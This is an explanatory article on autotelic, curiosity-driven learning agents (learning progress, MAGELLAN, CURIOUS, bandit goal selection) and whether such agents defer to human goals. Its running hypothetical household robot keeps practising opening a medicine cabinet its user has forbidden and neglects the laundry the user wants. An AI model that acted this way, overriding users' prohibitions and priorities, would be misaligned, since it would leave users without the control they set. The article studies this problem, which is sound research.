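# Deference to human-specified goals in autonomous learning agents

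## What does it mean for an agent that sets its own goals to defer to people?

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that generates, selects and pursues its own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the adjective, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Such an agent continually acquires skills and knowledge without a fixed assigned task, much as an infant practises by grasping and throwing whatever is within reach. Researchers call this open-ended learning. People still have views about what the agent should learn and what it should leave alone. A human-specified goal is an aim, a prohibition or a ranking of aims that a designer or user gives the agent. Deference means letting those goals direct, limit or override the ones the agent would otherwise choose.

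An imaginary household robot can practise four things: stacking cups, sorting laundry, opening the medicine cabinet and folding paper. Nobody has told it which to practise, but its user cares most about the laundry and forbids opening the cabinet. This example is much simpler than a real case would be. Most experiments on autotelic agents take place in simulation, with robot arms or agents built on language models, and no household has a robot like this yet.

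The usual reason for letting a robot choose its own practice is that its designer cannot foresee every task or every home. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, point out that engineers normally design an agent's behaviour around the situations they expect, which leaves it helpless in others. Kitchens differ in layout and contents, so a tidying robot that leaves the factory with a fixed set of skills will have the wrong ones for many kitchens. A robot that learns on the spot might acquire the skills its kitchen requires.

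van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, place this kind of freedom at the top of a ladder. At the bottom, a system finds its own way to an assigned goal. Higher up, it also breaks the assigned task into sub-goals of its own. At the top, its only assignment is to learn as much as possible. They concede that the top rung is remote from what industry asks of robots, since most robots have one specific job, but they think the techniques useful wherever the job is vague or the surroundings keep changing. The price is that nobody can list in advance what the robot will learn. The designer of the household robot does not know whether a given home has a medicine cabinet, let alone that the cabinet is off limits. The ignorance that makes autonomy attractive also prevents the designer from writing down all the prohibitions beforehand.

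### How such an agent learns

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard picture. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward signal. The rule that links states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

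$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the robot earns 1 whenever a sock lands in the right basket and 0 otherwise, then over many attempts it should get better at putting socks in baskets.

That robot would learn only to sort socks. To pursue many goals, an agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule for acting that takes both the current state and the current goal as inputs. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The description could be the coordinates where a cup should end up, or a sentence like "white shirts in the left basket". Given both parts, a single network can learn to stack or fold depending on which goal the input describes.

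The same survey describes learning by hindsight, a technique that lets a robot learn much more from the same amount of practice. Suppose the robot aims a shirt at the left basket and the shirt lands in the right one. The algorithm relabels the failed attempt as a success at putting a shirt in the right basket, and learns from it. This is awkward for deference because the robot can also learn to achieve goals it never selected. If it knocks the medicine cabinet open while reaching for a cup, relabelling the accident teaches it how to open the cabinet.

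An autotelic agent runs all this in a loop. It observes its situation, picks a goal, attempts it, scores the attempt with that goal's progress function, and updates both its policy and its rule for picking goals. In ordinary goal-conditioned learning, experimenters supply the goals. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it picks its own goals, even from a list engineers wrote, so the household robot with its four activities qualifies. More advanced agents also invent goals, so engineers can't solve the problem just by leaving the cabinet off the list.

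### What makes a goal worth practising

The agent needs some reason to pick one goal over another. Intrinsic motivation can provide one, as a reward signal that the agent computes for itself from novelty, surprise or growing competence. Barto argues that this is compatible with reinforcement learning, where reward comes from the environment, because the "agent" in the theory is only the component that learns from reward. Everything else counts as its environment, including the rest of the robot's machinery. A designer can therefore add a mechanism that generates curiosity rewards without changing the learning algorithm.

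People often confuse intrinsic motivation with internal motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use the example of a child who does homework in the hope of a dream job. The motive comes from inside the child, but it is extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Under their stricter definition, a motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever those pieces stand for. A drive towards surprising situations is intrinsic in this sense, but a drive to keep the battery charged is not, because it depends on a particular reading meaning energy. A purely intrinsic reward therefore cannot depend on what things mean, so it is the same for a bottle of pills and a cup if they are equally unfamiliar.

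Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, sorts the mechanisms into three families by the part of the system whose knowledge they measure.

- Novelty-based motivations measure a memory. The robot earns reward for meeting things it has seldom or never stored, such as a new kind of paper.
- Prediction-based motivations measure a predictor. The robot earns reward when events depart from its forecast, as when a stack of cups that should have stood falls over. This is the surprise family.
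- Competence-based motivations measure a skill. The robot attempts a goal, checks the result, and earns reward according to how well it did or how much it improved.

Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse, and Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complain in *Novelty or Surprise?* that much of the literature does so. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human exploration, defines novelty as how infrequently a state has occurred, and surprise as how unexpected it is given the previous state, the action and a learned model of the world. An empty laundry basket that the robot has seen a hundred times is not novel, but it is surprising if the robot filled it a minute ago. A tower of twelve cups may be novel without being surprising if every step of the building went as predicted.

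A robot rewarded for surprise, measured as raw prediction error, could watch clothes tumble behind a dryer's glass door indefinitely, because their motion never becomes predictable. Rewarding the *reduction* of error avoids this problem, but Baldassarre notes that the resulting signal is noisier and slower. Competence, the agent's probability of achieving a goal when it tries, has a similar variant called learning progress, which is the change in competence on a goal over a period of practice. Competence-based signals matter most for deference because they presuppose goals and so directly affect which goal the agent takes up next.

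Baldassarre also observes that hunger returns some time after a meal, whereas intrinsic motivations tend to disappear permanently once the agent has acquired the relevant knowledge or skill. A robot driven only by intrinsic motivations would practise laundry until it had mastered it and then have no reason to continue, even though the user would still need laundry done every week.

### Explore first, then face the test

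The benefit of intrinsic motivation is hard to measure because it comes late, when the agent uses its skills. The common solution is to split the agent's run into two phases. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition built this way. A simulated robot arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. In the intrinsic phase, it explores freely for 15 million time steps, nearly 21 hours of simulated time, with no tasks, goals or rewards from outside. In the extrinsic phase, it faces 50 new tasks. In each task, it sees an arrangement of the objects and has 50 seconds to reproduce it from a different starting position. An object scores 1 for sitting exactly on its target and 0.25 for sitting 10 centimetres away. The competition proved very hard, and REAL-X was the first system to beat chance.

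For a finite list of possible tasks, their objective amounts to choosing the robot's parameters $\theta$ so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{g} \tau(g)\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_g \mid \pi_\theta\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the robot's controller, and $\pi_\theta$ is the goal-conditioned policy they produce. $R_g$ is the total reward the robot earns when its goal is $g$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many attempts, and $\tau(g)$ is the probability that the test poses task $g$. The robot's aim is to find the parameters that give the highest average reward over tasks drawn from the environment. It must find them in the first phase, before it knows which tasks will come up, and can rely only on the objects and the physics staying the same.

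Some researchers do not treat later test scores as the goal of autonomous learning. Colas and colleagues regard them as a proxy, since human play does not aim at any specific future task either. Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness without mentioning tests, as a process that keeps producing, over an infinite horizon, elements that an observer considers novel. But the two-phase formula is the usual way to state what a *useful* open-ended learner should achieve, so its omissions matter.

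The formula leaves out which tasks people care about. Suppose $\tau$ gives the household robot's four activities equal weight, and the first phase could produce either of two robots (the numbers are invented). One succeeds 90% of the time at cups, cabinet and paper, and 30% of the time at laundry, for an average of 0.75. The other succeeds 90% of the time at laundry, 50% at cups and at paper, and never at the cabinet, for an average of 0.475. The first robot scores much higher, but it would not satisfy a user who mainly wants laundry done. If laundry instead has a weight of 0.7, cups and paper 0.15 each and the cabinet zero, the first robot scores 0.48 and the second 0.78. The problem is worse when practice time is short. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) observes that robots that set their own goals spread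 their limited exploration over every task they discover and so acquire shallow skills, including some at tasks their users will never ask for.

The formula also leaves out which behaviour people forbid, and changing the weights does not fix this. If the cabinet has a weight of zero, skill at opening it adds nothing to the robot's test score. The robot may still open it dozens of times in the first phase, perhaps because practice with hinges helps with the laundry cupboard. The formula counts only rewards from the second phase, so anything the robot spills or breaks while exploring does not count against it unless the damage lowers a later score.

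### Relevance, prohibition and precedence

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, a scheme for representing people's aims inside a robot, divide the alignment of such robots into a prescriptive side (pursue what people want) and a proscriptive side (avoid what they do not want). The prescriptive side covers two demands that are worth pulling apart. Among their own examples, one user wants a robot to learn to manipulate fruit, with a view to jobs that will come later. Another wants it to discard the rotten fruit from a shop bench, which is a job for now. A robot could be good at either and bad at the other. That makes three things that deference can require:

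- **Relevance**: the agent learns what people will need.
- **Prohibition**: the agent does not practise or explore what people rule out.
- **Precedence**: the agent drops its own goal when a person gives it another.

The household robot can satisfy any one of these and still fail the rest. If it spends most of its week on laundry but occasionally opens the medicine cabinet to see what is inside, it satisfies relevance but breaks a prohibition. If it avoids the cabinet but stacks cups all day, it keeps the prohibition but learns little that its user needs. It might practise laundry diligently and leave the cabinet shut, but fail on precedence by finishing its current basket before fetching a clean cup the user has asked for. Or it might stop as soon as the user speaks and start the laundry as told, but do it badly because it has practised only paper folding.

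Prohibiting an action takes more than removing it from the agent's goals. If "open the cabinet" is removed from the list, the robot can't choose it as a goal, but it may still open the cabinet while pursuing another goal or by moving clumsily. If the user is worried about pills ending up on the floor, these openings are just as bad.

Evidence on all three together is scarce. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing relevance with current language models. The researchers gave an AI coding assistant a body on a small simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, encouraged it to be curious, and assigned no task. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each. The underlying model did not change, so anything a copy learned had to be in the text files it wrote as its memory. The researchers then set four goals and compared these agents with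 newcomers. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while the newcomers got 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. One of the weaker builders had recorded the false belief that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and its towers grew taller after the researchers erased that belief. Another agent spent most of its thirty hours laying out pictures on the ground and never learned to climb. Free play on this island thus taught the agents a fair amount that was useful later, but which useful things each agent learned depended largely on luck.

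Cloos and colleagues offer an opinion, but no measurements, on when instructions should take precedence over an agent's own goals. They warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions, and they want agents that, like children, play when the setting allows it and strictly obey when it does not. Their test could not show whether the agents would do this, because each goal arrived in the opening message of a fresh session and no agent ever had to abandon a goal it had chosen for itself.

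## How does learning progress tell an agent what to practise?

The agents on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island were encouraged only in general terms to be curious, and one of them spent most of its time laying out pictures. Learning progress gives an agent a more definite rule, which is to practise the goals at which it is improving and leave alone those it has already mastered or can't learn.

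Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress as a future gain:

$$LP_t(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

Here $P_t(g)$ is the agent's competence on goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training, where an episode is one attempt at a goal. $P_{t+k}(g)$ is the competence it would have after $k$ more episodes on that goal. The agent can't compute the difference between them because it hasn't done the extra practice yet. Almost every method instead uses the gain over the last $k$ episodes, $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$, on the assumption that the recent trend will continue. This assumption is reasonable in the middle of a learning curve but poor at either end. A robot that has just mastered a skill has a large recent gain but nothing left to learn, while a robot about to succeed for the first time has no recent gain.

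After a week of practice, the household robot's record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Activity | Competence before | Competence now | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sorting laundry | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Opening the medicine cabinet | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Folding paper | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

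The robot has become worse at laundry. This happens easily in a neural network, because training on one goal alters parameters that other goals depend on. If the robot ranked activities by the signed change in skill, laundry would come last, below paper folding, and the robot would go on forgetting it. Many methods therefore use absolute learning progress, which ignores the sign and so detects forgetting as well as improvement. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) explains that a recent loss of skill is evidence that renewed practice would be useful.

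### Why novelty and prediction error are worse guides

Researchers call the tumble-dryer trap the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that sits in front of a television showing static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, express it by splitting the agent's next observation $o'$ into two parts:

$$o' = f(s', a) + \varepsilon$$

The first part follows from the new state $s'$ and the action $a$, so the agent can learn it. The second part, $\varepsilon$, is noise unrelated to either, so the error it causes never goes away. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness, since every frame of static is new. Rewarding the *fall* in error works better because noise adds about as much to the old error as to the new one, so the difference shrinks towards zero once the agent has learned $f$.

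Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, tested this with an image classifier and a controller that chose which of four groups of pictures to train it on. The labels in one group were reliable. In the other three, the researchers kept redrawing labels at random, so between 50% and 75% of them were noise. A controller rewarded for prediction error mostly chose the noisiest group, and the classifier's loss over the whole run was 23% higher than with random choice. A controller rewarded for the change in loss avoided this, but it did no better than random choice and took longer to reach the same final loss.

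Agents can fall into the same trap without a television. In a second experiment by the same researchers, agents had to cross a chain of rooms while seeing only a small area in front of them. Every turn revealed something the agent could not have predicted, so agents rewarded for prediction error spent more of their time turning and less moving forward. In the largest layout, with six rooms, they did barely better than agents with no curiosity reward.

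Another natural idea is to practise whatever is neither too easy nor too hard. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, show when this agrees with learning progress. If competence $b$ follows an S-shaped curve over time, its rate of improvement is proportional to

$$b(1-b)$$

which is largest at $b = 0.5$. An agent that picks goals of middling difficulty is then also picking those on which it improves fastest. But if the task is to guess whether a screen will flash black or white at random, competence stays at 0.5 forever. A rule based on middling difficulty would keep the agent there, whereas its learning progress would be zero.

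Pappalardo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the advantage carries over to choosing among many goals. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. When every goal counted equally, agents that chose goals by absolute learning progress did better than agents that chose uniformly at random and agents that chose goals of intermediate difficulty.

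### From predictions to goals

Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should earn reward when an observation reduces its prediction error, as Blad and colleagues recount. In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system that tracked how fast prediction error was falling in different regions of a robot's sensations and movements. Kaplan and Oudeyer also hypothesised that the human brain computes something similar. By 2013 Baranes and Oudeyer had applied the measure to goals, so that a robot tracked its competence at reaching targets it had set for itself.

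According to Ten and colleagues, engineers first adopted learning progress as a practical device for autonomous learning. The theoretical justification came later, when Lopes and Oudeyer showed in 2012 that always practising the task with the largest available gain is close to optimal, provided that extra experience brings diminishing returns.

### Why progress is hard to estimate

An agent must estimate its competence, or probability of success, from the successes and failures it observes. To measure learning progress, it then subtracts one estimate from another, which compounds the noise. According to Ten and colleagues, comparing estimates from close together in time gives misleading results, while comparing estimates from far apart takes more data and time.

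Suppose the robot's true success rate on some goal stays at 50%, and the robot compares its last ten attempts with the ten before. Chance alone produces a gap of about 0.18, on average, between the two success rates. Absolute learning progress counts that gap as progress, so a coin toss looks almost as worthwhile as the laundry in the table above. With 100 attempts in each group, the average gap falls to about 0.06, but the robot needs 200 attempts at every goal and is slower to detect when it has stopped learning.

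That might be tolerable with four goals, but agents that take goals in ordinary language can have thousands or millions. Gaven and colleagues describe the usual ways of handling so many.

The most accurate way to measure learning progress is to stop training at intervals and re-test the agent on every goal. This detects transfer, the effect of practising one goal on competence at another. For example, a robot that learns to fold napkins will probably also get better at folding towels. But re-testing every goal takes too many episodes to be practical. With 25,000 goals, testing each one just once after every 1,000 episodes of practice would take 25 test episodes for each practice episode, and a single pass or fail is too little to estimate competence at a goal.

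The alternative is to update the estimate for a goal only when the agent practises it. This takes no extra work but misses transfer, so the robot's record for towels stays blank however many napkins it folds. Each goal also gets very little data. In Gaven and colleagues' version of this method, the agent remembers up to 100 outcomes for each goal, but 500,000 episodes spread evenly over 25,000 goals come to only 20 each.

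A compromise is to have an expert sort the goals into groups and pool the results within each group. This works well when the groups are right, but if they are wrong, an average can hide a goal the agent is learning quickly among many that it isn't. The method also ignores transfer between groups, and someone has to define the groups in advance, which is awkward for an agent meant to handle goals nobody foresaw.

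### How MAGELLAN predicts competence

MAGELLAN replaces the separate records with a single learned predictor. The agent is a language model that acts in a text world, and a second copy of the model learns to predict whether the agent will succeed.

1. The predictor receives a goal and a description of the scene as text. A small network on top of the language model turns its internal representation of that text into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated competence $C(g)$.
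2. The agent attempts a goal, and the system stores the goal with its outcome $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps the 5,000 most recent results.
3. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the penalty $-[r \log C(g) + (1-r)\log(1-C(g))]$ on those results. A forecast of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the agent succeeds and 2.3 if it fails, so confident mistakes are expensive.
4. The system saves a copy of the predictor each time it updates it, and keeps the last 100.
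5. To measure progress on any goal, it puts the goal to both the newest and the oldest saved predictor. Absolute learning progress is the gap between their answers: $|C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)|$.
6. The agent picks its next goal in proportion to these gaps, except for a share of purely random choices that falls from 100% at the start to 20%.

The fifth step makes the method efficient because both predictors work on goals the agent has not tried. The system can estimate progress on towels from what happened with napkins. This depends on the language model representing similar goals in similar ways, which the original model did not do well enough. When the researchers froze its representations and trained only the small network on top, the agent never got beyond the second of the four categories of task. Letting training change the representations brought goals of the same kind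 closer together and separated impossible goals from possible ones.

Gaven and colleagues built a text world called Little-Zoo to test this. It contains furniture, water, plant seeds and baby animals, and each goal combines an instruction with a particular set of objects. The easiest instructions are to grasp something. Growing a plant requires water, growing a herbivore requires a grown plant, and growing a carnivore requires a grown herbivore. Raising a lion therefore takes at least ten correct actions, and the agent can take at most fifteen actions.

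The researchers drew 25,000 goals from about 20 million. Of these, 80% were impossible, though it often takes some knowledge of the world to see why. For example, an agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water. Grasping goals made up 16%, and only about one goal in a thousand involved growing a carnivore. An agent choosing at random would waste four attempts in five on impossible goals and almost never practise growing carnivores, the hardest task.

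Each method trained an agent for 500,000 episodes, in eight runs with different random seeds. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach a 90% success rate in every category. Agents that updated only the goals they practised never mastered carnivores. Agents with expert groupings learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the researchers had put all the impossible goals into a separate group. They say the grouped method would have failed completely if those goals had been mixed in with the rest.

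On goals the agents had never practised, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 for the method that counts only practised goals. The last figure reflects a default assumption, because that method has no information about unpractised goals and assigns them a competence of 0. The method was therefore wrong by 0.98 on grasping, which its agents did almost perfectly, and exactly right on carnivores, which they never learned to grow. MAGELLAN's forecasts were least accurate on carnivores, where they were off by 0.30 because it overestimated how well the agent's skill would carry over to new examples.

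Another test replaced the whole set of goals partway through training. If the agent was improving at carnivore goals at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar, and the agent carried on about as well as with expert groups. If the agent had just mastered the easier tasks and wasn't improving at anything, MAGELLAN had no advantage over the other methods without groups. Learning progress helps an agent exploit a promising area once it has found one, but finding the next one still depends on random attempts.

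These experiments used a language model of 248 million parameters, tiny by current standards, in a small text world where every action has a predictable result. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) gives a more specific reason for caution. The study trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, using a setup partly modelled on MAGELLAN. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, even on topics held out of training. But on topics far from the training data, the predictions matched how consistently a model gave the same answer more closely than they matched its accuracy. When a model reliably chose the same wrong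 option, it predicted success.

These were factual questions, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with MAGELLAN's forecasts about actions. If it does, a robot that settled into folding every towel the same wrong way would become more consistent, its predicted competence would rise, and the rise would count as learning progress when the robot chose its goals.

### Do people follow learning progress?

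People often persist with a problem long before they have any success. Someone trying every combination on a lock fails until they find the right one, so their competence and their learning progress, as usually measured, both stay at zero until then. Yet each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress, meaning progress that people can infer from what they know about the problem before their performance changes.

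In one experiment, 175 undergraduates played a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a participant chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was right. Nobody told the participants which potions to learn, and they received no extra payment or credit for learning any of them.

For a potion that a participant had not yet solved, the researchers measured how much of the search remained:

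$$1 - \frac{\text{different sequences tried}}{\text{sequences possible}}$$

The short recipes had 12 possible sequences and the long ones had 24. Someone who had tried nine sequences for a short recipe would have a quarter of the search left. The measure dropped to zero once they found the recipe.

The researchers then compared several mathematical models of how participants chose their potions. A model combining past success with latent progress fitted best, with an average weight of 0.63 across participants. A similar model that also took account of which recipes shared parts had a weight of 0.22, and the one using ordinary learning progress had 0.12. Participants tended to choose potions they had not yet mastered, especially those they were close to solving, but a group of eight mostly repeated a few potions they already knew how to make.

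This is good evidence that people look ahead in a way that most artificial agents do not, but weaker evidence against ordinary learning progress as a general account of human curiosity. The researchers designed the game to separate the two measures, with fixed recipes and reliable feedback, so that participants could work by elimination. Few skills can be learned that way. A person learning to juggle, for example, can't rule out the wrong throws one by one. The participants also chose goals from a fixed menu, whereas people outside the laboratory invent their own.

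Language models don't necessarily choose what to practise as people do. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the game to five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during free play, but did much worse in a test on all the potions because they kept remaking those they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as student participants, changed little. An agent built on a language model may therefore need an explicit measure of progress, rather than relying on the model to choose what to practise.

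### Where recent gains mislead

Blad and colleagues (2026) question whether learning should be tracked by changes in measured performance. They point out that a network's loss can plateau and then fall abruptly, or rise before it improves. A measure based on loss would register no learning during the plateau and negative learning during the rise, even if the network was learning something useful throughout. They propose checking instead whether an example pushes the network's parameters in a direction in which they have been moving steadily. Random noise pushes the parameters in inconsistent directions, so its effects largely cancel out.

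Agents using this measure still solved the six-room layout, where agents using prediction error had failed. But in the controlled picture experiments, the measure ranked the tasks in the same order as the ordinary change in loss, so Blad and colleagues have not yet shown that it detects learning hidden by a plateau. They also concede that some of what a network learns, such as memorised labels, may never be useful.

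*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) raises a different problem with how agents measure progress. They usually look at immediate performance, but some agents adapt to a task over several attempts. A robot might do badly on its first basket of laundry in every new home, yet need fewer baskets in each new home before it does the laundry well. Measuring only the first basket would miss that improvement. The paper proposes comparing performance after adaptation, but leaves testing this to future work.

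Pappalardo and colleagues show that choosing the goal with the largest expected gain is the best policy if three conditions hold: all goals matter equally, practising one goal has no immediate effect on the others, and practice now does not change how much the agent can gain from practice later. The last two conditions fail in most neural networks. For example, practising cup stacking might improve a robot's grip and so speed up everything it learns afterwards, but the robot's learning progress on cup stacking would not include that benefit.

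In their Craftax experiments, they chose a single target, such as reaching a dungeon, collecting 64 pieces of wood or placing a furnace. They multiplied each goal's learning progress by its importance, which was zero for everything but the target. The agents had made no progress on the target, so the product was zero for every goal and gave them no guidance on what to practise. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agents succeeded 2% of the time when the target was the dungeon, and never when it was the wood or the furnace.

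The researchers then asked a language model, before training began, which goals were likely to help with which others and what an agent should be able to do before attempting each one. Agents that combined those judgments with learning progress reached 44% on the dungeon, 17% on the wood and 79% on the furnace. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both kinds of agent ended up about equally good, but those with the extra judgments got there sooner. Agents that practised only the target never succeeded at any of the four in the final test. These figures are averages over five widely varying runs, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 79%.

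### Learnable is not the same as wanted

The remaining condition, that all goals matter equally, bears most directly on deference. Ten and colleagues compare three mathematical theories of what curiosity is for. In the first, the value of a learner's knowledge is its confidence on each question, weighted by how likely that question is to come up. In the second, it is the learner's competence at each task, weighted by how important the task is to the learner. The third, Lopes and Oudeyer's version of the learning-progress theory, has no such weights. An agent that follows it should therefore acquire the broadest set of skills it can in the time available, regardless of what anyone needs those skills for.

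In the table at the start of this section, the medicine cabinet has the highest learning progress of the four activities. The calculation includes neither the user's ban on opening the cabinet nor the user's preference for laundry. Laundry comes second only because the robot has been getting worse at it. If its competence at laundry had stayed at 0.50, meaning that half the socks went into the wrong basket, its learning progress would be zero, the same as for paper folding. A childproof latch on the cabinet might make matters worse, because if the latch were difficult but learnable, the robot would have more to gain from practising on it. Its learning progress there would fall to zero only once it could open the cabinet reliably.

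## Why is choosing a goal a bandit problem?

The robot can measure its learning progress only on activities it has tried recently, and working on one activity leaves less time for the others. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a chooser repeatedly picks among options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In each round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. For a robot that sets its own goals, each goal is an arm, each attempt is a pull, and the payoff is learning progress.

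The usual measure of success is regret, the payoff lost by comparison with a stated benchmark. In the simplest case, each arm $i$ has a fixed average payoff $\mu_i$, and the benchmark is a gambler who knows which arm is best and pulls nothing else. If the best arm pays $\mu_*$ on average, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_i (\mu_* - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[N_T(i)]$$

where $N_T(i)$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $i$. If laundry pays 0.1 less than the best activity and the robot practises it 30 times, those attempts add 3 to its regret. A robot that explores too much wastes rounds on poor arms, while one that explores too little may never find the best arm.

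### The strategic student

Lopes and Oudeyer put the choice of what to practise in these terms in 2012, using the figure of a strategic student. The student has $T$ hours to divide among $K$ topics and wants the highest average mark. If $C_i(n)$ is the mark on topic $i$ after $n$ hours of study, the task is to choose the hours $n_1, \dots, n_K$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} C_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_1 + \dots + n_K = T$$

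Suppose the household robot has four hours to split between cup stacking and laundry (the numbers are invented). Successive hours of cup stacking would raise its competence by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and successive hours of laundry by 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. If it always picks the activity with the larger next gain, it spends two hours on each and gains 1.15 in total. No other schedule does better, because those are the four largest gains.

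This works because the gains on each activity shrink with practice. Suppose the robot can also fold paper, and the first two hours of folding bring no gain but the third brings 0.90. Three hours of folding and one hour of cups would gain 1.30, but a robot that always takes the largest immediate gain would never start folding.

A real student doesn't know these curves and has to estimate them while learning, a problem bandit algorithms can handle. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Roy and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to teaching software that offers each pupil the activity in which they are currently progressing fastest.

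The gains on a topic add up to the total improvement on it, so a student who collects the most progress also ends with the highest average mark. This isn't true if the payoff is absolute learning progress. A robot whose competence at laundry falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and climbs back to 0.7 has collected 0.4 of absolute progress but is no better at laundry. A robot could therefore have low regret by that measure without being very skilled.

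### The rule in CURIOUS

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) applied the bandit formulation to a simulated robot with two cubes on a table. The robot had four kinds of goal: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a target, lifting a cube to a target, and stacking one cube on the other. The system treated each kind as one arm of the bandit. It chose a kind first, then picked the exact target at random.

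In about one episode in ten, the robot tests itself on a random kind of goal. The system averages the recent test results to estimate competence, then subtracts an older average to get learning progress. It chooses the next kind of goal with probability

$$p(i) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{ALP(i)}{\sum_j ALP(j)}$$

where $ALP$ is absolute learning progress, $N$ is the number of kinds of goal, and $\epsilon$ is the share of choices made at random. The first term is an exploration floor. It gives every goal some practice, so the robot can find out whether a goal that was too hard has become learnable.

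Suppose that in another week the household robot has made the progress shown below, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The progress figures add up to 0.55, so the robot chooses the cabinet with probability $0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.30/0.55$.

| Activity | Absolute learning progress | From the floor | From progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.291 | 0.341 |
| Sorting laundry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.123 |
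| Opening the medicine cabinet | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.436 | 0.486 |
| Folding paper | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |

The robot makes nearly half its attempts at the one activity its user has forbidden, and only about one in eight at the activity its user cares about most. Even if its progress on the cabinet fell to zero, the robot would still make one attempt in twenty there because of the exploration floor.

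The rule depends only on the relative sizes of the progress figures. If they were all a hundred times smaller, the probabilities would be the same, so a robot that had almost finished learning would still give the cabinet 49% of its attempts for a gain of 0.003. At that scale, most of the measured progress would probably be noise.

CURIOUS also uses these probabilities to decide which memories to learn from. If a kind of goal has a probability of 0.6, the system draws about 60% of each training batch from episodes in which the relevant object moved, and relabels them as attempts at that kind of goal. The household robot would also devote about half of its learning from memory to the cabinet.

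CURIOUS works well by its own standard. Colas and colleagues added goals that the robot could not achieve, such as pushing cubes that moved around out of its reach. With four achievable kinds of goal and seven impossible ones, a robot choosing at random spends 4/11 of its time on goals it can learn. CURIOUS learned the achievable goals faster than random choice, and its advantage grew with the number of impossible ones.

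The researchers contrast their robot with robots that must do what an engineer wants, and summarise its instructions as "do whatever you want, but be curious". Engineers still decided which kinds of goal it could choose, because they wrote them by hand.

### Why the payoffs keep changing

A slot machine pays the same on average however long the gambler plays, but the learning progress available from a goal shrinks with practice. A robot that has raised its competence at cups from 0.1 to 0.9 has at most 0.1 left to gain. The payoffs are therefore non-stationary, meaning they change over time, so old observations can be misleading.

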